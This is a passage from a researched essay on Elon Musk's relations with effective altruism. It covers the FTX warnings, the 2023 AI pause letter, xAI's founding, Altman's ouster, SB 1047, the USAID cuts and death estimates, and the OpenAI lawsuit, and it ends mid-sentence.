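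Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the discussions. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. They described dishonesty and inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and said that Bankman-Fried had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner after promising to share control. Two people said that the leaders treated the complaints as "he said-she said", and a senior member complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". The Centre for Effective Altruism held some kind of internal inquiry in 2019, and Bankman-Fried left its board that year, but the Centre would not tell TIME why he left.

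Most of TIME's sources spoke anonymously, and some had fallen out with Bankman-Fried. Bouscal, who agreed to be named, was a close friend of Mac Aulay, whom some of the movement's leaders distrusted after disputes at the Centre. But the accounts are consistent, and TIME saw documents and emails from that period. In December 2022 Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, opened an independent investigation. MacAskill and Beckstead cited it when they declined to answer TIME's questions, and Karnofsky did not respond.

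None of the people who gave the warnings claimed to have foreseen the fraud, which prosecutors date from 2019, after the confrontation. They had no proof of a crime, and nobody has accused the movement's leaders of one. MacAskill could fairly say that he did not know customers' money was missing. His later support for Bankman-Fried is harder to defend, because people who had worked closely with Bankman-Fried had already told MacAskill that he was dishonest. MacAskill still told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam", and he vouched for him to Musk without reservation.

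MacAskill also had reasons to think well of Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund gave $33 million, about a fifth of all the money it gave, to three organisations connected with MacAskill: $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $17.9 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Nothing suggests that MacAskill profited personally, but he believed the money could help save humanity, which gave him a strong incentive to trust Bankman-Fried. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

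Critics say the movement produced Bankman-Fried, and in a practical sense it did, by giving him his career plan, his first investors and his first staff. But most of the colleagues who tried to remove him in 2018 were also effective altruists, and they gave up jobs and money to do it. Their ethics did not require them to overlook lying for the sake of donations. The failure lay more with leaders who had no process for checking a major donor and relied on their personal judgement of a friend.

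### The billionaire people remembered

The collapse made Musk look shrewd. He said afterward that Bankman-Fried had set off his "bullshit meter", and one EA Forum member credited that suspicion with keeping Bankman-Fried out of Twitter. The texts partly support this, since Musk did ask whether the money was real. But most of his objections at the time concerned blockchains, and he accepted MacAskill's assurance about Bankman-Fried's character. Five weeks before FTX failed, Axios reported that Bankman-Fried was the one who withdrew.

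In July 2022 Prater wrote that effective altruism had "yet to take hold", in an article that ran only because of Musk. Musk's fame therefore introduced the movement to people who had never heard of it, and by the autumn his post and texts had tied it to him, the richest man in the world. A Fast Company headline read "Sam Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk just killed effective altruism".

Bankman-Fried did much more to shape the movement's public image than Musk's praise for a book had, because he had presented his whole business as a form of charity. One FTX advertisement showed his photograph beside the words "I’m on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good." Semafor wrote that he "seemed to embody" the philosophy. When he turned out to have spent his customers' savings, journalists could connect the crime with the cause without exaggerating. The details that came out afterwards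 fit the story. Torres points to his private jets and $35 million penthouse, when effective altruists had described him as living modestly. TIME points to a dinner he hosted for MacAskill's book at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head.

The association has lasted and has spread from the movement to Anthropic. In September 2026, the conservative commentator Strom (2026) wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* that much of the company's original funding came from the round Bankman-Fried led. Tallinn and others had in fact backed Anthropic a year before that round, but Bankman-Fried did invest $500 million, which allowed the company's opponents to link it to a convicted fraudster.

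## The pause letter, xAI and the OpenAI board, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Its rivals rushed to launch similar products, and the dangers of AI, once a topic for conferences, became front-page news. Three events in 2023 led the press to cover effective altruism and Musk together, though the links between them were often looser than the coverage suggested.

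### A request for six months

On March 28, 2023, FLI released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how well companies followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic material, legal liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research.

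The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 had agreed on rules for them. OpenAI had recently written that independent review might become important "at some point" before companies trained new systems, and FLI answered, "That point is now."

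More than 1,000 people had signed by the time newspapers reported the letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers at DeepMind. Sam Altman did not sign. The letter leaked before FLI was ready, and pranksters added names to it. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the false names included Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI then began checking signatures, and its page now shows 31,810.

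No leading laboratory announced a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Signers mostly wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. This was a small sample of people who chose to reply, but it helps show what signers believed, which Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell from FLI's 2015 letter. In 2023 many signers believed that AI was moving too fast, a much weaker claim than that it might kill everyone.

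### Musk's name and Musk's money

Musk also signed the letter, and his name made the headlines. TIME ran *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), the New York Times ran *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.*, and Axios ran *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec observed that the public heard the opinions of only a few signers, such as Musk and Max Tegmark, while the signatures of hundreds of experts gave the letter its credibility.

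His signature also drew criticism. People suspected that he wanted to slow down OpenAI, which had succeeded without him. Tegmark told Reuters that the suspicion was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI says that its own staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that the other signers first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whose work FLI had cited, thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it.

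In its first report, which Arise News carried as *Musk, Experts Urge Pause on AI Systems, Citing 'Risks to Society'*, Reuters cited the European Union's register of lobbyists and said that the Musk Foundation was FLI's primary funder. It also named Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group in London, as a funder. Two days later, Reuters repeated the claim about Musk in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and afterwards corrected "primary" to "major".

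The correction was justified, although Musk had been a major donor. PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave FLI €3.5 million (about $4.2 million) in 2021, which made it the largest donor on FLI's list for that year. But FLI's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor "by far", because of an unconditional gift in 2021 that serves partly as an endowment. Both statements can be true only if the list left out Buterin's gift. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, nearly all of it from the endowment, so by then it could operate without Musk's money. FLI also says that donors have no influence over its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board.

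There is no evidence that Musk commissioned the letter. Tallinn, who had also invested in Anthropic, was much more involved in it, but hardly any headlines mentioned him.

### Objections from both sides

FLI had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the association in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that FLI was spreading fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds", and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the damage AI systems do now. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose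 their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

They were right about the central demand. A pause on larger models would have done nothing for a worker already filtering the outputs of existing ones, or an artist whose pictures a company had already used. They were less fair in writing that FLI addressed none of the ongoing harms. FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs before it mentioned losing control of civilisation. Its demands also included liability and watermarking, and they said they supported watermarking. Tegmark replied that people should take both kinds of risk seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors agreed with the letter.

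People who feared extinction complained about the same mixture for the opposite reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thought FLI had run together the risk that AI may spread falsehoods and take jobs with the risk that it may kill everyone, although the two need very different remedies. He also disliked FLI's demand that developers be confident a system's effects would be positive before they built it, a test few new technologies could ever meet. He thought that if FLI wanted a ban because the next systems might be deadly, it should have argued for one.

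Mowshowitz supported the letter anyway. He expected the pause itself to achieve little, because companies could keep gathering data and refining their methods, then train a somewhat better model six months later. He valued it as practice at cooperating, since rivals who had stopped together once, when little was at stake, might do so again when the danger was serious. He gave some weight to the worry that a longer pause could backfire, because chips would keep improving and the first training run afterwards might bring a sudden leap in capability.

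Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and he argued in TIME for much harsher measures. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, agreed with Yudkowsky but signed because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction. Other effective altruists welcomed the letter but worried about its timing, because the public might conclude that they had raised a false alarm if nothing terrible followed GPT-4. Some were also uneasy about Musk's involvement.

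Effective altruists had no common position on the letter, even though Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* and other reports connected many of the letter's supporters with longtermism. FLI had a longtermist outlook and some effective altruist money, but most signatories had neither, as far as Struckman and Kupiec's interviews can show.

### One sentence in May

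On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that avoided nearly all of these arguments. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that a longer statement can bury its message and that "people might object to small details".

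The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the open letter on extinction risk, as did Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Musk did not sign, according to Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

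| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Known large funders | Vitalik Buterin, the Musk Foundation | Open Philanthropy (over 90%) |
| Request | A six-month pause, then regulation | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority |
| Dangers it named | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Extinction |
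| Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All signed |
| Musk | Signed | Absent |
| Checks on signatures | Tightened after false names appeared | Email or personal contact |

Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The May statement had even less detail, as Meyer pointed out, but it did not ask anyone to stop. Meyer suspected that this was a big part of its appeal to Altman and Anthropic's leaders, since it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would lead people to think about policies.

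Meyer's suspicion is reasonable about the companies, but it does not explain why professors like Bengio and Russell, who had no need to advertise a product, signed both texts. The statement cleared up some of the ambiguity in the pause letter. A person might have signed the March letter out of concern about fake news or unemployment, but anyone who signed in May was endorsing only a claim about extinction. The statement also showed that the subject could make headlines without Musk, although his part in the March letter had helped to make the subject news.

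Effective altruism had closer ties, at least financially, to this statement than to the pause letter. VentureBeat reported that over 90% of the Center's money came through Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks had become interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, but said he had never been an effective altruist and that the field "can, and does, stand apart" from the movement.

### Musk starts his own laboratory

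According to Nevada business records, Musk incorporated a company called X.AI on March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter. By mid-April, newspapers were reporting that he had obtained thousands of Nvidia processors and was recruiting from DeepMind and other labs. On July 12 he announced xAI, whose stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Its website listed Hendrycks as an adviser. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are listed as signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

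Musk gave his reasons that evening in an online discussion with two members of Congress, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. He said that he would pause work on superintelligent AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He had decided instead to "grow an AI in a good way", by making it as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity's survival, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He distrusted programming morality into a machine, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and a system with explicit moral rules might do the opposite of what they required.

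Relying on a machine's curiosity is a weak plan for safety. Scientists' interest in mice does little to benefit the mice. A machine curious about people might keep a few of them or experiment on all of them, and one curious enough about something else might use up whatever people need to live. Bostrom's warning about the paperclip maximiser applies to a curious machine too. Musk's worry about whose values a company would build into its AI is more serious, but it also applies to xAI, where someone must decide what counts as truth-seeking.

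Founding xAI did not strictly contradict the letter. FLI had asked for a pause that covered all the key developers, and a person can favour such a pause without being willing to stop alone. Musk had reasoned this way before, when he helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google, and in 2023 he applied the same reasoning to OpenAI and Microsoft. Two days after xAI's launch, he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

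His other remarks fit less well. In March he had signed a demand that governments step in if companies did not pause quickly. In July he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before regulating it, but he also predicted a machine smarter than any human within five or six years. On that timetable, regulation would begin shortly before such a machine arrived. He also had other motives. In May he had told CNBC that he was "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off, as Pastis (2023) recalled in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

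The strongest complaint is that Musk did not mention xAI when he signed. A new company has the most to gain when its rivals pause, and xAI had no model that a limit set at GPT-4 would have held back. FLI argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which is probably true, but the pause would still have helped xAI. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures. The Verge places the signing shortly before xAI's incorporation, while the Nevada incorporation date puts it after, but in either case Musk was preparing to compete with the companies he wanted to pause.

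None of this makes the letter a trick, since Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and the people who drafted it had no stake in xAI. But he is no longer only a critic of the AI race. Piedmont Exedra reported that when his lawyer protested at the trial that the risk of extinction was real, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers answered that it was "ironic that your client is developing the same technology". She would not let the parties argue about AI's dangers in front of the jury. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her saying that people did not want to "put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" either.

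It is unclear how much influence Hendrycks had at xAI. VentureBeat treated his appointment as the clearest sign yet that all four of the best-known labs were bringing ideas about existential risk to the public. It cited Hendrycks's funding and Musk's ten-word post about MacAskill's book as evidence of xAI's ties to effective altruism, though these ties are weak compared with Anthropic's.

### The removal of Sam Altman

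On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Staff revolted, Microsoft intervened, and Altman returned within days.

Because the board explained so little about why it had removed Sam Altman, other people supplied a motive. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had worked for Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' devotion to the movement. According to this explanation, people who feared AI had tried to stop a company that was building it too fast.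 Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as quickly as possible, readily repeated it.

Some evidence supported the story. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had objected to the paper. After dismissing him, the board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger.

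But Toner and McCauley had only two of the board's six votes. To get a majority, they needed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and neither was known as an effective altruist. People on both sides had also publicly warned of the risk of human extinction from AI. Altman, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, had all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement six months earlier. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati for the last days of the crisis, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

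In May 2024, former director Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after her paper came out, he misled other directors to try to push her off the board. That month, she and McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that senior employees had privately complained to the board about his dishonesty.

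Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their decision, so outside evidence matters more. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him. These findings contradict the early story about effective altruism but do not vindicate the directors. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning.

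In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. The court heard Murati's deposition in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked whether Altman had been truthful with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another.

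Sutskever took much of the material in his memo from Murati, so their evidence is less independent than it looks. Both also supported Altman's return once the company seemed about to collapse. Still, neither came to the board through effective altruism, and their complaints match the reason the board gave on the first day.

Part of Murati's testimony makes it harder to separate concerns about Altman's honesty from concerns about safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason than most to mind being misled about a safety review. Toner's and McCauley's backgrounds may have affected how seriously they took such reports, but those backgrounds do not explain where the reports came from or why Sutskever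 wanted Altman gone.

Musk sided with the board that week, at least in that he trusted Sutskever, whom he had helped recruit from Google in 2015. He wrote on X that he was very worried, and that Sutskever had a good moral compass and would not have acted so drastically unless he believed it was necessary. He also said the public should know the board's reasons because advanced AI was so powerful and risky. He had good grounds for asking, but he was also running a competitor that stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles.

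## Musk against the movement's causes and companies, 2024–2026

In July 2023 Musk suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before regulating it. But on August 26, 2024 he wrote on X that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", which most of the safety groups that effective altruists fund also supported.

### The California bill

SB 1047 covered only the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) lists the bill's main requirements. Developers would have to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, guard their models against hackers, report security incidents and protect whistleblowers. They could also be liable if their software ran out of control.

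The bill's co-sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the Open Philanthropy grantee behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, likened the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*, according to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI came out against the bill a week before the final vote in the state assembly, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

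Musk called his decision to support SB 1047 "a tough call" that would upset some people. He argued that the state should regulate AI like any other product that might endanger the public, and said he had been advocating this for over 20 years, although his well-known warnings began only in 2014. His support deserves some credit because the bill would have applied to his own company. xAI had just opened a large computing centre in Memphis and planned to train models there that would probably have crossed the bill's threshold. The pause he had asked for in March 2023, by contrast, would mainly have held back his rivals. But SB 1047 would have bound them too, and OpenAI disliked it, so endorsing it did not put him at much of a disadvantage against Altman.

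Anthropic supported the bill more cautiously than Musk did, after working to keep what it saw as excessive legal burdens out of the final version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Fortune (2024) reported.

By then Musk was spending heavily to elect Donald Trump, and after the election Trump asked him to lead a cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). One of its first targets was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for much of the world's work against malaria and HIV.

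### The end of USAID

Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Musk's staff moved into USAID's offices within two weeks, and on February 3 Musk wrote that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". On March 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the administration had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. The agency closed on July 1.

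An unsigned and very hostile article, *The worlds first trillionaire is a killer*, calls the resulting deaths an "undeniable consequence of DOGE's actions". That gives Musk too much responsibility, since Trump ordered the freeze and Rubio was legally in charge of the agency. But Musk's staff did much of the work, and he boasted about it.

The cuts hit the cause that effective altruism began with. DevelopmentAid's *One year on* (2026) reports that the health research group KFF found the administration had ended about 80% of USAID's 770 global health awards, which were worth about $12.7 billion. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that the cancelled awards had supported 2.3 million people on HIV drugs. In Yemen, American cuts to the World Food Programme ended food aid for 2.4 million people. Malaria deaths rose sharply in northern Cameroon after medicine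 supplies broke down.

The administration argued that USAID had misspent billions and "has little to show since the end of the Cold War", WBHM's *Study* reported on the day the agency closed. An effective altruist might accept part of this. The Center for Global Development's estimates imply that American health aid saved a life for every $3,457 on average, while humanitarian and food aid saved one for every $17,837. Someone who wanted better value could have moved money from humanitarian and food aid to health. The administration reduced both, though it cut health less. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, new commitments fell by 33% for health and by 58% for humanitarian and food aid.

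### Musk's denials and the missing data

At a cabinet meeting in February 2025, Musk said that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention and restored it immediately, which health officials disputed. By mid-March he had written that "No one has died as a result of a brief pause" in foreign aid. The columnist Nicholas Kristof responded in the New York Times by naming people in South Sudan who had died after losing their medicine, including a ten-year-old boy with HIV. In May, Bill Gates accused Musk of killing the world's poorest children, and Musk called Gates a liar.

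Musk's sentence referred only to a pause, but the pause led straight to the cancellation of most of the programmes. His claim is also hard to check by counting deaths, partly because of the cuts. The Center for Global Development found in December 2025 that the website of the American malaria programme was still down and that the HIV programme had published no recent monitoring data. It said that without such information any estimate of lives lost was "guesswork", though its researchers had little doubt that many people had died. Researchers have therefore had to use models to estimate the number of deaths.

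### How many deaths

The Center uses the simplest method, which is to multiply the dollars cut by the number of lives that a dollar of aid usually saves. This is GiveWell's reasoning about bed nets in reverse. Health spending was $3.1 billion lower in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024, which at $3,457 per life comes to about 900,000 deaths. Humanitarian spending fell by $1.9 billion, which adds about 109,000. If the baseline is 2023, when health spending was much lower, the total drops from about one million to 510,000. The estimate based on new commitments, which show where spending is heading, is 670,000 to 1.6 million deaths a year.

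These figures may be too high because they are based on the assumptions that the programmes cut were of average effectiveness and that nobody else replaced the money. Officials spared some of the most effective programmes. Nigeria's lawmakers, for example, quickly voted an extra $200 million for health, although American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million. Other rich countries were cutting aid at the same time.

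*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) instead compared death rates in 133 poorer countries between 2001 and 2021 by how much USAID money each received per person. According to UCLA, where one of the researchers works, the models allowed for differences in population, income, education and health systems. High levels of funding were associated with a 15% lower death rate overall and a 32% lower rate among children under five. The researchers projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 without the money, including 4.5 million among young children.

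That is more than two million deaths a year, well above the Center's range. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* points out that the projection assumes an almost complete end to USAID's work. This is one reason for the higher figure, since some of the largest health programmes survived in reduced form. The method also depends on the statistical controls. If countries that received more American money were also improving for reasons the models did not include, the researchers credited USAID with lives that something else saved.

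A later study, *Financing the transition*, extended the analysis to aid from all donors, using data from 93 countries. It estimates that fairly mild cuts would cause 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030, with an uncertainty range of 6.2 million to 12.6 million, and that severe cuts would cause about 23 million. Collins (2026) reports the larger figure under the headline *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, though the study also counts cuts by other countries.

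| What the estimate covers | Method | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US health and humanitarian aid, 2025 (Center for Global Development) | Fall in spending × lives saved per dollar | 510,000 to 1 million |
| Cuts to the US HIV programme, to January 2026 (DevelopmentAid) | The modelling platform ImpactCounter | 175,000 |
| Near-complete end of USAID, to 2030 (Cavalcanti and colleagues) | Past link between funding and death rates | 14 million |
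| Cuts by all donors, to 2030 (*Financing the transition*, Collins) | Past link between funding and death rates | 9.4 million (mild) to 23 million (severe) |

Smaller studies reached similar conclusions. *Aid cut, lives lost* (Cummins, 2026) estimated that maternal deaths among people in humanitarian need in six West and Central African countries could rise by an average of 45%. The estimate assumes that no other funding quickly replaces the lost aid, and is based on how health spending has affected maternal deaths in the region in the past.

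Even the size of the cut is uncertain. *Financing the transition* cites a 67% fall in American health aid in 2025, worth more than $9 billion, about three times the drop the Center found in actual health spending. Cancelled awards, new commitments and money paid out are separate measures, and payments on old awards can continue for months after officials stop making new ones.

When Devex (2026) asked USAID about the study of all donors, a spokesperson attacked what *The Lancet* had published about the origins of COVID and did not address the study's method. In a CNN report carried by Madison365, Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development advised caution about the precise numbers but thought the overall conclusion was probably right. The best-supported range is hundreds of thousands of deaths in the first year, and the figures in the tens of millions depend on what governments do for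 the rest of the decade.

### What the movement's funders did

GiveWell could not replace the American government's funding. It estimated that the United States had been spending $12 billion to $15 billion a year on global health. By April 2025, GiveWell had approved about $18 million in emergency grants. By its own count, it made 131 grants worth $418 million over the whole year, and 25 of these, worth about $53 million, were direct responses to the cuts. At the Center for Global Development's average cost per life saved, $53 million would save about 15,000 lives. That is a large number for a charity, but less than 2% of the Center's higher estimate for health.

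GiveWell therefore looked for places where a small sum would keep a larger programme going. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to an Uncertain Future for Global Health* (2025) describes how this worked with seasonal malaria medicine, which health workers give to children in the rainy months, usually July to October. Planning has to begin well before the rains, and the freeze interrupted it. In April GiveWell promised six West and Central African countries that it would pay if the American money did not come back, so their governments could keep preparing. The money returned in time for most of them. GiveWell paid for some of the preparations in all six countries and for part of the campaign in only one. It believes some of the campaigns might not have happened without the promise.

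Other grants replaced money that the cuts had taken from programmes GiveWell already supported. GiveWell had bought 4.4 million bed nets for Ituri, a province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but no partner would pay to distribute them any more. It therefore also paid for shipping, warehouses, training and deliveries, and estimated that the campaign would prevent 5,700 deaths. It sent three million malaria tests to Nigeria, kept a cholera trial in Bangladesh going after it lost its American funding six months in, and joined Open Philanthropy in paying for small teams of advisers inside six African health ministries.

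The charities on GiveWell's list were less exposed to the USAID cuts than most because they relied more on private donors. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *How the USAID cuts are affecting our partner charities* gives the example of Helen Keller Intl. The US government ended all of the charity's American-funded projects, but its vitamin A programme continued because most of the money came from philanthropy. Other providers of vitamin A did lose their funding, and with more money Helen Keller Intl could have taken over some of their work.

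Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, raised its support for the following year, setting aside $175 million for programmes GiveWell recommended in 2026. Its record grant for mosquito nets in the Congo came that August.

The movement's leading funders spent more on global health in these years, while Musk helped end far more global health spending than they could replace. He could have applied their methods to a government budget and kept the programmes that saved the most lives per dollar. Cancelling most of the agency's awards within weeks left little time to compare them.

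### The lawsuit and the subpoenas

Musk was again on the same side as many AI safety groups in his dispute with OpenAI. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity", by which he meant that they had used an organisation founded to benefit humanity to enrich themselves and Microsoft.

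OpenAI was trying to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business, which worried people who had no stake in Musk's companies. A nonprofit board can, at least in theory, stop a dangerous project that investors want to continue, and several safety groups campaigned for OpenAI's board to keep that power. One of them was Encode, a small organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047. In December 2024 it filed a brief supporting Musk's request for a court order to block the change.

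In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. They wanted to know whether Musk had funded or directed the criticism. That October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, and he refused to hand over the documents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also denied receiving money from Musk. He said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

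Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to join the case on Musk's side, and that it was fair to ask who was paying for the campaign. There was some basis for suspecting Musk, who had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and whose foundation was a large donor to it again in 2021. But OpenAI did not need a person's messages to legislators to ask about funding, and the groups had their own reasons to oppose the change. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, whose job concerned the company's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by commenting.

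OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. Musk's case still went to trial in Oakland the following April. He asked for $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) says he also wanted to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, disrupt the partnership with Microsoft and set a precedent for nonprofit law. It also notes that OpenAI and SpaceX were both preparing to go public at the time.

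In May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. Such deadlines generally run from when a person knew, or should have known, about the wrong. OpenAI had created its for-profit company in March 2019, five years before Musk's first suit, and he had discussed such a company with its founders in 2017. Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, the question Encode and the other groups cared about.

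### "Misanthropic"

Musk's remarks about Anthropic began as a rival's taunts. In September 2025 he said that a win for the company "was never in the set of possible outcomes". In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the "constitution" that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Musk replied that every AI company is destined to become the opposite of its name, so Anthropic would end up "Misanthropic", as Storyboard18 reported. He also praised the company that month, writing on January 15 that it had "done something special with coding", although he complained that it had cut off xAI's access to Claude.

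The tone changed in February, and the posts came close together:

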